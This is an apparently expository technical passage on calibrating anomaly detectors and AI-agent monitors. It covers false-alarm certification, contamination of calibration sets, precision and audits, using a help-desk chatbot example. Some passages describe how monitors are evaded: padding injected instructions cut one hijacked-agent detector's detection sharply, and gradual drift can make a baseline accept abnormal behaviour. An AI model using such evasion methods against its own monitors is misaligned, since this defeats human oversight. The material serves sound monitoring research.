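*Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance* (Keevers, 2020), a report from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, gives an example in which 97% of normal items belong to one group and 3% to another that looks quite different. A detector set to flag 5% of normal items overall may flag nearly all of the smaller group because such items are rare. It would then need to flag only 2.1% of the larger group.

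If the smaller group were help-desk customers who write in another language, the company would have about 500 false alarms a day, as planned. About 300 would come from these customers, because every one of their conversations would raise an alarm. If the company then advertised in their country and their share rose to 10%, the overall rate would become 11.9%, or about 1,190 false alarms a day, even though neither group had changed its behavior. Uneven false-alarm rates between groups are a common reason the overall rate later differs from the planned one.

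Keevers simulated a change in the mix of two groups of equal spread between calibration and later traffic. With a single threshold, some changes more than doubled the false alarm rate, while changes in the other direction lowered it below the target.

DonkeyRail's flag rates varied widely by task. At its default threshold, it flagged none of Sol's 48 ordinary replies, two of 48 paraphrases, and all 48 replies in each of two tasks that involved copying, quotation and reuse of a template. Xiao made each task a quarter of the test, so the overall rate was 51% and the problem was obvious. If 95% of replies were ordinary and 5% were quotations, the overall rate would be 5%, even though the monitor would still flag every quotation.

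The remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which is called Mondrian calibration. When the monitor can tell which group an item belongs to, for example from the language of the conversation, it compares the item only with calibration scores from that group. In simulated data with six groups, Araz and Spannowsky found that one pooled calibration set gave the right false alarm rate overall, but the average p-value, which should be 0.5, was 0.66 in one group and 0.33 in another. Separate calibration brought all six averages close to 0.5. The deployer has to define the groups before looking at the scores, because choosing groups to isolate a few odd items would invalidate the guarantee on the false alarm rate.

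Keevers proposes a method for cases where an item's group is unknown. The deployer builds a detector for each group, sets each threshold for a false alarm rate of α, and raises an alarm only if every detector flags the item. A normal item from any group raises an alarm only if its own group's detector flags it, which happens at most a fraction α of the time. The overall false alarm rate therefore stays at or below α for every mix of groups.

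This protection can reduce detection, because a harmful item escapes if even one detector classifies it as normal. Keevers built a detector for each of the ten handwritten digits, then removed each detector in turn and tested whether the other nine flagged its digit as an anomaly. With detectors based on neural networks, the remaining nine flagged at least 77% of the anomalies for seven of the digits, but only 24% of sevens, 29% of nines and 1% of ones, perhaps because a one is a plain stroke and several other digits contain similar strokes.

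Guaranteeing a rate separately for each group also requires the full number of examples from each group. To certify a 5% rate with 95% confidence for each of five topics, the help desk would need 59 conversations per topic, or 295 in all. To have 95% confidence that all five guarantees hold together, it would need about 99% confidence in each, which takes 90 conversations per topic, or 450 in all. A 1% rate with the same joint confidence would take 2,295 conversations in all.

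Rare groups are the main difficulty. If one group makes up 3% of traffic and the company samples at random, it has to collect almost 2,000 conversations on average to get 59 from that group. Seeking out those customers' conversations would be easier. The company's original 20 conversations are too few to calibrate any topic separately for a 5% target. The largest topic, passwords, has six conversations, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, or 14%.

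### Bad examples in the calibration set

Real traffic may already contain the harm that the monitor should catch. If a share ε of conversations is harmful and nobody removes them, the chance that n random examples include at least one is:

1 − (1 − ε)^n

If 1% of traffic is harmful, a set of 20 conversations has an 18% chance of including a harmful one, and a set of 299 has a 95% chance. Certifying a 1% false alarm rate takes at least 299 examples, and with exactly 299 the threshold has to be the highest score among them. A company that collects that many without checking them for harmful conversations will almost certainly include one, and if harmful conversations score high, one of them will probably set the threshold.

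Suppose one of the help desk's 20 conversations was secretly harmful and scored 88. A threshold set at the highest score would be 88 instead of 71, and the monitor would catch none of the five harmful test conversations. The second-highest score would still be 71 or slightly below. More generally, if b harmful examples score above all the normal ones, the k-th highest score overall is the (k − b)-th highest normal score, as long as b is less than k.

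A lower-ranked threshold is therefore more robust. With 299 examples, the company can certify a 5% false alarm rate using the ninth-highest score as the threshold. If the three highest-scoring examples are harmful, that threshold is the sixth-highest of the 296 normal scores. The average false alarm rate falls from 3.0% to 2.0%, which makes the monitor less sensitive but still usable.

Using a lower-ranked score as the threshold works only if the share of harmful examples is well below the target. Suppose the company sets a 1% target with 1,070 examples and uses the tenth-highest score, but each example has a 1% chance of being harmful. The set will then contain ten or more harmful examples 63% of the time. If they all score above the normal ones, the threshold will be a harmful example's score.

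For large calibration sets, we can work out the limits exactly. The deployer sets a threshold that a share α of all calibration examples exceed, and a share ε of these examples is harmful. If all the harmful examples score above the threshold, only a share α − ε of the set is both normal and above it. If none of them does, the whole share α is normal. Normal examples make up 1 − ε of the set, so the realized false alarm rate lies between these limits:

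(α − ε)/(1 − ε) and α/(1 − ε)

With 1% of the examples harmful, the limits are:

| Target false alarm rate | All harmful examples above the threshold | None above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 5.05% |
| 1% | 0% | 1.01% |

Contamination can thus push the false alarm rate far below a strict target, but not far above it if only a few examples are harmful. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that contamination often makes the false alarm rate much lower than intended and can substantially reduce detection. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, 5% contamination reduced a nominal 5% false alarm rate to about 0.9%. Both papers warn that false alarms can exceed the target when the contaminating examples score lower than normal ones. A polite request for something dangerous might score this way, but the upper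 limit keeps the excess small as long as such requests are rare.

These limits apply only to setting the threshold. If harmful examples also enter the data used to learn the monitor's scoring rule, the rule itself changes, and similar harmful conversations may start to look normal.

The company's staff can check for contamination by reading mainly the highest-scoring conversations and removing any that are harmful, because harmful examples with low scores hardly affect the threshold. They have to keep the harmless conversations, including the customer's error log, however odd they look.

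### A few of one's own examples or many of someone else's

A small sample of the company's own traffic has a large sampling error, while a large sample from elsewhere may have a large mismatch. We can compare the two directly. With n of its own examples, the standard deviation of the company's false alarm rate is about √(α(1 − α)/n). If a borrowed threshold misses the target by b, the company's own sample has the smaller typical error when:

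n > α(1 − α)/b²

If the target is 1% and a borrowed threshold flags 2%, it misses the target by one percentage point, and the formula gives n = 0.01 × 0.99/0.01² = 99. The next table applies the formula to the studies above. Where the formula gives fewer examples than the minimum needed to raise any alarm, the table shows that minimum.

| Borrowed calibration data | Target | Rate on the new traffic | Own examples with a similar typical error |
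|---|---|---|---|
| 380,000 collisions outside the mass range (Araz and Spannowsky) | 5% | 8.7% | 35 |
| 200 curated prompts, MTK detector (Tehabsim and colleagues) | 5% | 11.6% to 27.2% | 19 |
| 10,000 WildChat prompts (Karne) | 1% | 2.0% to 3.6% | 99 |
| Another area of regulation, median case (Sadhu and colleagues) | 5% | 7% | about 120 |

In the first row, 35 collisions from the right place would do as well as 380,000 from the wrong one. These figures are approximate because a bell curve describes the error poorly when so few scores lie above the threshold. Borrowed data can also be better than a small sample from the right source. When Thai and Nguyen pooled images of other products from the VisA collection, the average false alarm rate for a new product was 6.0% at a 5% target. By the same formula, an inspector would need about 475 images of the new product to do better, although the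 average hides differences between products.

The choice between borrowed data and the company's own examples depends on whether the mismatch between them, measured as the difference in false alarm rates at the threshold, is larger than the sampling error of the company's own examples. The company can't measure this mismatch from borrowed data alone, however much it has, so it needs some of its own traffic.

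Testing a vendor's threshold on 20 normal conversations can reveal a large mismatch but will usually miss a smaller one. Suppose the company rejects a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal conversations if it flags three or more of the 20. The company would then reject a threshold that actually flags 27.2%, like MTK's on Mistral, about 94% of the time. It would reject one that flags 8.7%, as in the physics study, only 25% of the time.

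Even examples from the company's own website may not represent its later traffic. The 20 trial conversations came from invited customers, who may differ from the public as much as one chat collection differs from another. A random sample from the first day after launch would match later traffic better, and the company would have thousands of conversations to choose from.

With a very strict false-alarm target, such as 0.1%, a rank-based monitor can't raise any alarm until the company has collected at least 999 of its own conversations. Until then, the company needs a threshold from a vendor or an assumed curve, which it can start checking as soon as the help desk opens. At a true false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 10,000 normal conversations would rarely produce more than 16 alarms. If the monitor raises 40 on the first day, staff can read those conversations to find out whether the threshold is too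 low or someone is attacking the chatbot.

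## What small calibration sets cost in missed detections and wasted alarms

Staff who review alarms will notice if most of them are false, but nobody reads the harmful conversations that the monitor lets through. A company with few calibration examples has to set a high threshold to be confident about its false alarm rate, so its monitor misses more of these conversations.

### The price of a certified threshold

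Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve shifted up by 2. The AUROC is then 0.92. If the company knew the curve for normal scores exactly and had a 5% false-alarm target, it would set the threshold at 1.645, and the monitor would catch 64% of harmful conversations.

A company that has only a sample, and wants 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is at most 5%, has to set a higher threshold. The result depends on which examples it happens to draw:

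| Calibration examples | Threshold | Median false alarm rate | Median detection rate | Detection rate for the middle 80% of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest score | 1.2% | 39% | 18% to 59% |
| 299 | Ninth-highest | 2.9% | 54% | 46% to 61% |
| 1,000 | 39th-highest | 3.9% | 59% | 56% to 63% |
| Normal curve known exactly | 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 64% |

With 59 examples, the typical company misses 61% of harmful conversations instead of 36%, and one company in ten misses more than 82%.

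Most of this loss comes from the certificate. If the company only wanted an average false alarm rate of 5%, it could use the third-highest of its 59 scores and would typically catch 62% of harmful conversations. But 43% of companies that did this would have a false alarm rate above 5%.

A small calibration set leads to more missed detections when the target is stricter. The same 299 examples can certify a 1% false-alarm rate if the threshold is the highest score, but the monitor typically catches only 20% of harmful conversations, compared with 37% if the company knew the curve. The calibration set matters less when the scoring rule is better. If harmful scores were shifted up by 4 instead of 2, a certified 5% threshold from 59 examples would typically catch 96%, compared with 99% if the curve were known.

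### Stable rankings and unstable detection

Deng's August 2026 factory inspection study also shows how much detection can vary in practice. For each of three detectors and three types of photograph, Deng split the normal images three different ways, each time using 300 to build the detector and another 150 to set a certified 10% threshold.

One detector used features from the image model DINOv2. On one type of photograph, its AUROC averaged 0.974 and varied by only about 0.006 between the three splits. But the number of small defects it caught ranged from 15 to 29 of the same 33 (45.5% to 87.9%).

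The defects didn't change, so the difference must come from the normal images. Some of it may come from the 300 images used to build the detector, but the calibration images alone could shift the threshold substantially. With 150 calibration images, the middle 80% of thresholds would have false alarm rates between 3.7% and 8.5%. If many defects score close to the threshold, a small shift in the threshold can change the detection rate considerably. The AUROC also covered other kinds of defect, so it isn't a perfect comparison.

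### Why normal examples can't show the detection rate

Suppose two help desks have identical normal traffic. At the first, harmful conversations score 2 points higher than normal ones, as in the bell-curve example. At the second, harmful requests are polite and well formed, so they score the same as normal conversations. With a threshold of 1.645, the first monitor catches 64% of harmful conversations and the second catches 5%.

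Any set of normal examples is equally likely at both help desks, so a method that uses only those examples must give the same answer for both. Even a million examples would not show which help desk the company has.

An attacker can also lower the detection rate without affecting normal traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that look for signs that an agent is following malicious instructions planted in its data. One detector relied partly on the length of the text the agent's tools returned. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted instructions cut its detection rate from 77.1% to 3.3% at the same threshold. The paper did not check whether the longer instructions would still have fooled the agent.

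To measure detection, the company needs examples of harm. At a threshold of 53, its monitor caught four of the five harmful conversations that staff wrote. Even if those five were independent examples of the harm it will face, the true detection rate could be between 28% and 99.5%, with 95% confidence. To certify a detection rate of at least 80%, the company would need 14 independent harmful examples, and the monitor would have to catch them all. The result would apply only to the same kinds of harm.

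Reports from users or employees provide another check. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but such reports can't reveal misconduct that both the employees and the monitor missed.

### Estimating detection from unlabeled traffic

A company can also learn about detection without labeling any harmful conversations, as Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues showed in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the guarantee holds with high probability and within a stated margin. Their method needs three things:

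- a clean sample of normal items
- an unlabeled sample of real traffic, which contains some harmful items
- the share of harmful items in that traffic, written ε, or an upper bound on it.

Real traffic is a mixture of normal and harmful items, so the scores of the harmful part can be found by subtraction. For any threshold:

share of harmful items missed = (share of all traffic below the threshold − (1 − ε) × share of normal items below it) / ε

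Suppose 10% of traffic is harmful. If 95% of clean examples score below the threshold but only 88% of real traffic does, the monitor misses (0.88 − 0.90 × 0.95)/0.10, or 25%, of harmful items. The method chooses the highest threshold that keeps this estimated miss rate within the company's limit.

The detection guarantee holds even for a poor scoring rule, but the threshold may then be so low that the monitor flags much of the normal traffic. If the company knows only an upper bound on ε, the guarantee also requires that harmful items tend to score higher than normal ones. A loose bound leads to a lower threshold and more false alarms. The guarantee assumes that future harmful items come from the same source as those in the mixed sample, so it doesn't cover a new kind of attack.

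The main obstacle is the amount of data. The theorem requires each of the two samples to have more than this many items:

½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × ((2 − ε) / (ε × margin))²

Here 1 − δ is the confidence, and the margin is the extra share of harmful items that the monitor may miss because of sampling error. With 95% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, the requirements are:

| Harmful share of traffic | Items required in each sample |
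|---|---|
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion |

A help desk with 10,000 conversations a day would need more than 950 years to collect 3.5 billion. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer may be enough, but rare harm is hard to measure by any method of subtraction. If each sample had 10,000 conversations and the threshold flagged about 5% of them, chance would typically change the difference between the two flagged shares by 0.3 percentage points. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, all the harmful conversations could change it by only 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues also found small samples and small harmful shares difficult in their experiments, which used samples of 100 to 10,000 items.

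### How many alarms are genuine

The harmful share of traffic also determines how much of the reviewers' work is wasted. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine:

precision = (harmful share × detection rate) / (harmful share × detection rate + normal share × false alarm rate)

Suppose 10 of the help desk's 10,000 daily conversations are harmful and the monitor catches eight of them. With a 1% false alarm rate, it also raises about 100 false alarms a day, so 7.4% of its alarms are genuine. With a 5% rate, it raises about 500 false alarms, and only 1.6% of all its alarms are genuine.

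A stricter threshold improves precision, but it also catches less harm. The last two columns of this table use the bell-curve example with a shift of 2, in which detection falls as the threshold rises:

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Genuine share if 8 of 10 are caught | Harmful conversations caught, bell-curve example | Genuine share, bell-curve example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1.6% | 6.4 | 1.3% |
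| 1% | 100 | 7.4% | 3.7 | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 44% | 1.4 | 12% |

A larger calibration set makes the false alarm rate more predictable, but precision remains uncertain. With about 1,070 examples and a 1% target, most companies have a false alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.5%. If they catch eight of ten harmful conversations, their precision is between 5% and 14%. A change in the number of harmful conversations can affect precision more. With a false alarm rate of exactly 1% and 80% detection, precision is 0.8% when there is one harmful conversation a day and 45% when there are 100.

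For the same reason, a company can't expect a monitor's precision in a test to hold in deployment. In an example from *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), one detector had an average precision of 95.5% on two datasets where 100% and 82% of items were positive, meaning they were what it was meant to find. On a third dataset, where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by the formula above.

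Tests of agent monitors usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations in which attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items, and none of the evaluations varied this share. They then tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 on a set of agent runs, half of which were attacks. It caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless runs, so about 80% of its alarms were genuine. If only 2% of runs were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms would be genuine, and it would raise 203 alarms for every 1,000 runs. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, 0.4% of its alarms would be genuine.

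The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A company that calibrates only on ordinary runs may therefore underestimate its false alarm rate and overestimate its precision.

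### An audit of alarms from agent monitors

In October 2026, Yan, Gao and colleagues, in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, reported that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from widely used agent monitors were false. They examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and benchmark:

| Monitor | Benchmark | Alarms | False alarms | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
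| AgentDoG 1.5 (2B) | ATBench | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | ATBench | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | TraceSafe | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| StepGuard (4B) | TraceSafe | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |

These figures don't show what share of alarms would be false in a real deployment, because that depends on how common unsafe runs are. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark built partly from paired safe and unsafe runs, states that it evaluates monitors and does not measure how often agents behave unsafely in deployment.

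The share of alarms that are false could be much higher in real traffic. In its test, StepGuard raised 43 false alarms for 66 genuine ones, so 39.4% of its alarms were false. If half the test runs were unsafe, but only one run in 1,000 were unsafe in deployment, the same detection and false alarm rates would produce about 650 false alarms for each genuine one, and more than 99.8% of alarms would be false.

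Yan and colleagues also tested two of the monitors on a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, where 15.7% of alarms were false (638 of 4,054). The false share was 8.8% for AgentDoG (4B), compared with 45.4% on TraceSafe, and 26.1% for Granite Guardian, compared with 57.9% on ATBench. Both the share of unsafe runs and the kinds of run may have differed between benchmarks, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the lower false shares.

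False and genuine alarms had similar scores in the original four tests, so a higher threshold would not have solved the problem. Yan and colleagues instead trained a model to put likely false alarms first in the review queue. It learned from unlabeled alarms and, for each monitor and benchmark, 40 safe runs that had raised no alarm. About 23 of the first 27 alarms in the new queue were false, compared with 12 when alarms were ranked by the monitors' own scores and about 13 expected in a random order.

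This is a good use of a few normal examples, but the alarms still need review. The model only reorders the queue, and a genuine alarm may still be near the front.

### Limiting the false share of alarms

A company can set a target for the false discovery rate, which is the average share of alarms that are false, instead of the false alarm rate. At the help desk, which has ten harmful conversations a day, a false alarm rate of 1% means that at least 91% of alarms are false.

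The standard method for meeting such a target is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, describe how to apply it to a batch of m items. The company calculates a conformal p-value for each item and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With a target false discovery rate q, it finds the largest k for which:

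k-th smallest p-value ≤ q × k / m

It then flags the k items with the smallest p-values. If nearly all m items are normal, a p-value cutoff of q × k/m will flag about q × k normal items by chance, which is a share q of the k alarms.

To flag 10 of 10,000 conversations at a 10% false discovery rate, the company therefore needs p-values of at most 0.10 × 10/10,000, or 1 in 10,000. Conformal p-values can't be that small with fewer than 9,999 calibration examples. With fewer examples, the procedure can still raise alarms, but only if it flags more conversations at once:

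| Calibration examples | Fewest conversations it can flag in a batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4,762 |
| 299 | 334 |
| 999 | 100 |
| 9,999 | 10 |
| 99,999 | 1 |

If only ten conversations are harmful, a company with 999 calibration examples will almost never get an alarm. Even with 9,999 examples, the procedure can flag ten conversations only if all ten score above every calibration example. If eight harmful conversations and one normal one do so, it flags none of the nine. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) describes the same problem in a simulation with ten anomalies and 200 calibration examples. Unless the procedure raised false alarms, it had to flag all ten anomalies or none.

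Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, studied how many examples the procedure needs to detect about as much as it would if the distribution of normal scores were known. Their rule of thumb is:

n ≈ m / (q × k)

Here k is the number of anomalies the procedure could detect if the distribution were known, or 1 if there are none. For the help desk, with ten detectable conversations, this gives 10,000 examples. The procedure stays within its target false discovery rate with any number of examples, but with too few it misses anomalies.

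A monitor needs far fewer normal examples when anomalies are common. In simulations with 1,000 items and a 20% target, the rule predicted that about 20 normal examples would be enough if half the items were anomalies, and about 625 if only ten were. The results agreed well with both predictions.

Mary and Roquain also used the method to search for faint galaxies in telescope images. They had 3.3 million bright spots to test and 2.3 million examples of noise, which they made by reversing the sign of the darkest spots in the same images. With a 20% target, the procedure flagged 105 spots as likely galaxies. By the rule of thumb, about 157,000 noise examples would have been enough for that many detections.

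They also prove that if the number of normal examples is much smaller than the number of items tested, no method that uses only these data can always control the false discovery rate and detect as much as a method that knows the distribution of normal scores. The proof constructs two situations that look almost the same in the data. In one, any alarm would probably be false, and in the other, there is a real anomaly that a method that knows the distribution would find. Because the data barely distinguish the two situations, a method must either risk too many false discoveries in the first or miss the anomaly in the second. This is a worst-case result, so fewer examples may be enough when a method assumes more about the scores or when there are many clear anomalies.

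A better scoring rule can increase k. AdaDetect, a method from Marandon and colleagues, learns from the unlabeled batch as well as the normal examples. It splits the normal examples into two parts and trains a classifier to distinguish the first part from a mixture of the second part and the batch. Only the batch can contain anomalies, so a good classifier gives anomalies high scores. AdaDetect still controls the false discovery rate, but it sets aside the first part for training, and the second part must still be large enough to give small p-values.

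The false discovery rate is also an average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) distinguishes it from the actual share of false alarms in one set of alarms, which can be much higher. On a day with no harmful conversations, every alarm is false, so a 10% target only limits the chance of having any alarms to 10%. As with false alarm rates, the standard guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so a company using a single calibration set may do worse than the target every day.

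The company might use fewer calibration examples by testing smaller batches. With 100 conversations in a batch and a 10% target, a single alarm requires a p-value of at most 0.1%, which 999 calibration examples can provide. But most batches would contain no harm, and each harmless batch would have about a 10% chance of a false alarm. Testing 100 batches a day would therefore produce about ten false alarms. If the company also caught eight harmful conversations that day, more than half of its alarms would be false, even though each batch met the 10% target.

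## Choosing a calibration plan for a deployed monitor

A monitor that works in one deployment can fail in the next. Dubey tested this in August 2026 on 2,823 agent runs, using monitors that learned only from healthy runs, meaning runs without a failure. Each run's score was the highest it reached at any step. The threshold was the score that 5% of held-out healthy runs exceeded.

Dubey built a monitor from runs of the language model Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to another model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. When rebuilt from Llama's own healthy runs, it had an AUROC of 0.885. Changing only the threshold would have left the AUROC the same, so the switch to Llama also required refitting the monitor's definition of normal behavior. The refit takes only 1.7 seconds, so most of the work is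 in collecting the runs.

Dubey treats 15 healthy runs as the minimum for calibration, which is too few for the study's own 5% target. With 15 scores, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%. A program can still calculate a "95% quantile" of 15 scores, but the result will be the highest score or slightly below it. Even with the threshold at the highest score, 46% of deployers would have a false alarm rate above 5%, and a deployer could certify only that the rate is at most 18%.

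### Checks that need no calibration

Dubey also compared a monitor with fixed checks on the same runs. One check uses the results the agent's tools returned to recalculate the total the agent reported. Another tests whether the agent made every tool call the task required.

| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Check of totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
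| Check of totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

The monitor's 17% false-alarm rate could be partly bad luck. A threshold set at the highest of only 15 scores would flag 11 or more of 63 healthy runs about 8% of the time, even if the traffic hadn't changed.

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these same runs, which gave the checks an advantage. On 120 later runs, the two checks together, unchanged, caught 93% of failures and flagged none of 64 healthy runs. On Llama, also unchanged, they caught all 110 failures and flagged none of ten healthy runs.

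The checks have no threshold to calibrate, but a company still needs examples to support a claim about their false alarm rate. If it sees no alarms in 64 independent runs, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is at most 4.6%. The checks also work only for tasks where software can determine what the agent should have done. If a tool returns a wrong but plausible number, the agent's total will be consistent with that number and the check will pass.

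### A plan for the help desk

The help-desk company first chooses the session as its calibration unit, because its reviewers read whole conversations. It scores each session by its highest-scoring message and uses one session per customer. The reviewers can handle about 100 false alarms a day out of 10,000 sessions, so the company targets a 1% false-alarm rate. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes 299 independent sessions.

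The 20 trial conversations came from invited customers, so they don't count toward the 299. Instead, the company opens the help desk to 40 randomly chosen members of the public a day. The monitor scores their sessions but takes no action. Staff read every session and remove any harmful ones, but keep those that are unusual but harmless.

Collecting 299 sessions at this pace takes seven and a half days. Allowing for returning customers and abandoned chats, it should take a week and a half at most. A slower start also helps because a sample spread over eight days includes every day of the week. After the full launch, 299 sessions would arrive in about 43 minutes, all from the same time of day.

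Before anyone sees the scores, the company decides to use the highest one as its threshold. The table shows what it may then claim with 95% confidence:

| Independent sessions | Days at 40 a day | False alarm rate is at most | False alarms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 14% | 1,391 |
| 59 | 1.5 | 5% | 500 |
| 299 | 7.5 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 75 | 0.1% | 10 |

The claim should name the unit and the traffic it covers. With 299 sessions, the company could claim 95% confidence that the monitor will flag at most 1% of normal sessions, if they resemble those from the limited release. None of the four rows supports a claim about how much harm the monitor catches.

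The company can use additional sessions to improve detection instead of promising a lower false-alarm rate. With 2,995 sessions, it can set the threshold at the 21st-highest score and still certify a 1% rate. In the earlier bell-curve example, where harmful scores are shifted up by 2, this typically raises detection from 20% to 32%. But collecting 2,995 sessions at 40 a day takes two and a half months, and the chatbot will probably change in that time. The company would do better to launch with 299 sessions and collect the rest from full traffic over a week or two, with staff checking only the highest-scoring sessions for harm.

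### One threshold for every message

Scoring a session by its highest message score amounts to using one threshold for every message. In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues compared this rule with e-valuators, which train a separate classifier for each step of an answer and use the whole history of scores.

The single threshold was competitive with the e-valuators. On math problems, it flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps, while the e-valuators caught more but much later. One version of the e-valuator exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% on answers from the weaker of two language models. For harmful content, the single threshold had the highest detection rate on one dataset and an e-valuator did on the other.

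The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, with a false alarm rate near 30%, when the scores came from a model trained to judge mathematical steps. They caught about half when the score was the language model's confidence in its own words.

A single threshold also requires less calibration data, because the company doesn't need enough conversations of every length to train a classifier for each step. Its main weakness is that it doesn't account for how far along a conversation is. If scores tend to rise as a conversation goes on, long harmless conversations will cause a disproportionate number of false alarms.

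Schirmer and colleagues' method can also calibrate the threshold on unsafe examples, to limit missed detections instead of false alarms. By the same arithmetic, keeping the average miss rate to at most 5% takes at least 19 unsafe examples. With the company's five harmful conversations, the lowest possible limit is 1/6, or about 17%, and reaching it requires a threshold that catches all five. That threshold flags two of the original 20 normal conversations, a rate that would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day.

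### What to do before there are enough examples

During the limited release, the monitor only records what it would have flagged. This reduces protection very little, because staff read all 299 sessions anyway, and if one session in 1,000 is harmful, the company expects about 0.3 harmful sessions among them. A silent trial is riskier for a company that has already launched. If it has ten harmful sessions a day, about 80 would get through during an eight-day trial.

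Such a company can rank sessions instead of setting a threshold. If staff read the 50 highest-scoring sessions each day, their workload is fixed without any calibration. In the bell-curve example, they would find about three of the ten harmful sessions, but only afterward, so ranking can't block a harmful reply. Microsoft similarly says that anomalies from Sentinel, its security monitoring service, don't necessarily indicate malicious or even suspicious behavior, but that analysts can use them to guide investigations.

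Fixed rules can block replies from the first day. The help desk could, for example, withhold any reply that contains an address not on the customer's own account, which would catch the harmful conversation in which a user coaxes out another customer's address. Microsoft describes using an AI agent to draft such rules for other software. The agent uses an application's code and documentation to work out how it should behave, and people review the rules before they take effect.

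The company can also accept a higher false alarm rate if each alarm takes little effort to check. With 59 sessions and a 5% limit, it could have a second language model judge flagged replies instead of a person. Dubey's results suggest being cautious about relying on such a judge. Dubey assumed that a judge would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases, but a real one caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. In simulations with the measured rates, calling the judge only when needed took 6% of the calls that judging every step would take, but recovered only 43% of the detection.

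### Why repeated resets weaken the guarantee

A 95% guarantee covers one threshold from one calibration set. If the company draws a fresh set of 299 sessions every week and resets the threshold to the highest score, each threshold has about a 5% chance of a false alarm rate above 1%. Over a year, the company should expect two or three such thresholds, and there is a 93% chance of at least one. To be 95% confident about all 52 thresholds together, it would need 692 sessions a week.

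Resetting is more harmful when staff decide to do it after seeing the results. Suppose a vendor's threshold flags slightly more than 5% of normal sessions, and the company will accept it if it raises no alarms on 59 test sessions. The threshold has just under a 5% chance of passing. But if staff blame each failure on an unusual week and try again with new sessions, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is about 39%.

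One safe way to reset the threshold is to keep adding sessions to a single set and always use the highest score in it. The threshold can then only rise, so a false alarm rate that starts below the limit stays below it as long as traffic doesn't change. But the monitor becomes less sensitive each time the threshold rises.

Automatic updates can also raise the false alarm rate over time. Suppose the monitor resets its threshold every week to flag 1% of the previous week's sessions, not counting those that raised an alarm. Each reset leaves out the highest-scoring normal sessions, which lowers the threshold. The first reset raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.99%, and after ten resets it is 10.5%, or about 1,050 false alarms a day. The company can prevent this by returning flagged sessions to the calibration set once reviewers have found them harmless.

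If a monitor's baseline keeps every new example, an attacker can make an agent's behavior slightly stranger each week until the monitor treats it as normal. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a draft proposal and not an internet standard, would require two baselines for each agent, one covering the last 24 hours and the other about 90 days. A large difference between the two is itself a warning.

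### Auditing the threshold on fresh traffic

An audit keeps the threshold fixed and counts how often the monitor flags new normal sessions. After the full launch, the help desk can do this easily because its log contains every false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 1% and sessions are independent, there should be more than about 117 false alarms on only about one day in 20. The company doesn't have to read all the alarms, since the number of false alarms can't exceed the total.

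With only 40 sessions a day, the company would instead draw a fresh sample. Requiring no alarms would be too strict, because if the threshold is the highest of 299 scores, there is a 50% chance that at least one of the next 299 sessions exceeds it, even when nothing has changed. A better rule is to investigate if seven or more of the 299 raise a false alarm. This happens about 3% of the time if the true false-alarm rate is 1%, and about 80% of the time if it is 3%.

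That rule allows one look at the end. Staff who check every day will get more false warnings, for the same reason that repeated tests let a bad threshold pass. Schirmer and colleagues point to methods designed for continuous checking, including e-processes. An e-process is a running score that rises as evidence against a claim builds up. To test whether the false alarm rate is at most 1%, the company could start at 1 and update the score after each normal session:

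- after a false alarm, multiply by 0.02/0.01 = 2
- after no alarm, multiply by 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99

These factors compare a rate of 2% with a rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1% or lower, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often staff check it. If the true rate is 2%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 850 sessions on average. That would take about three weeks at 40 sessions a day, or about two hours at 10,000 a day.

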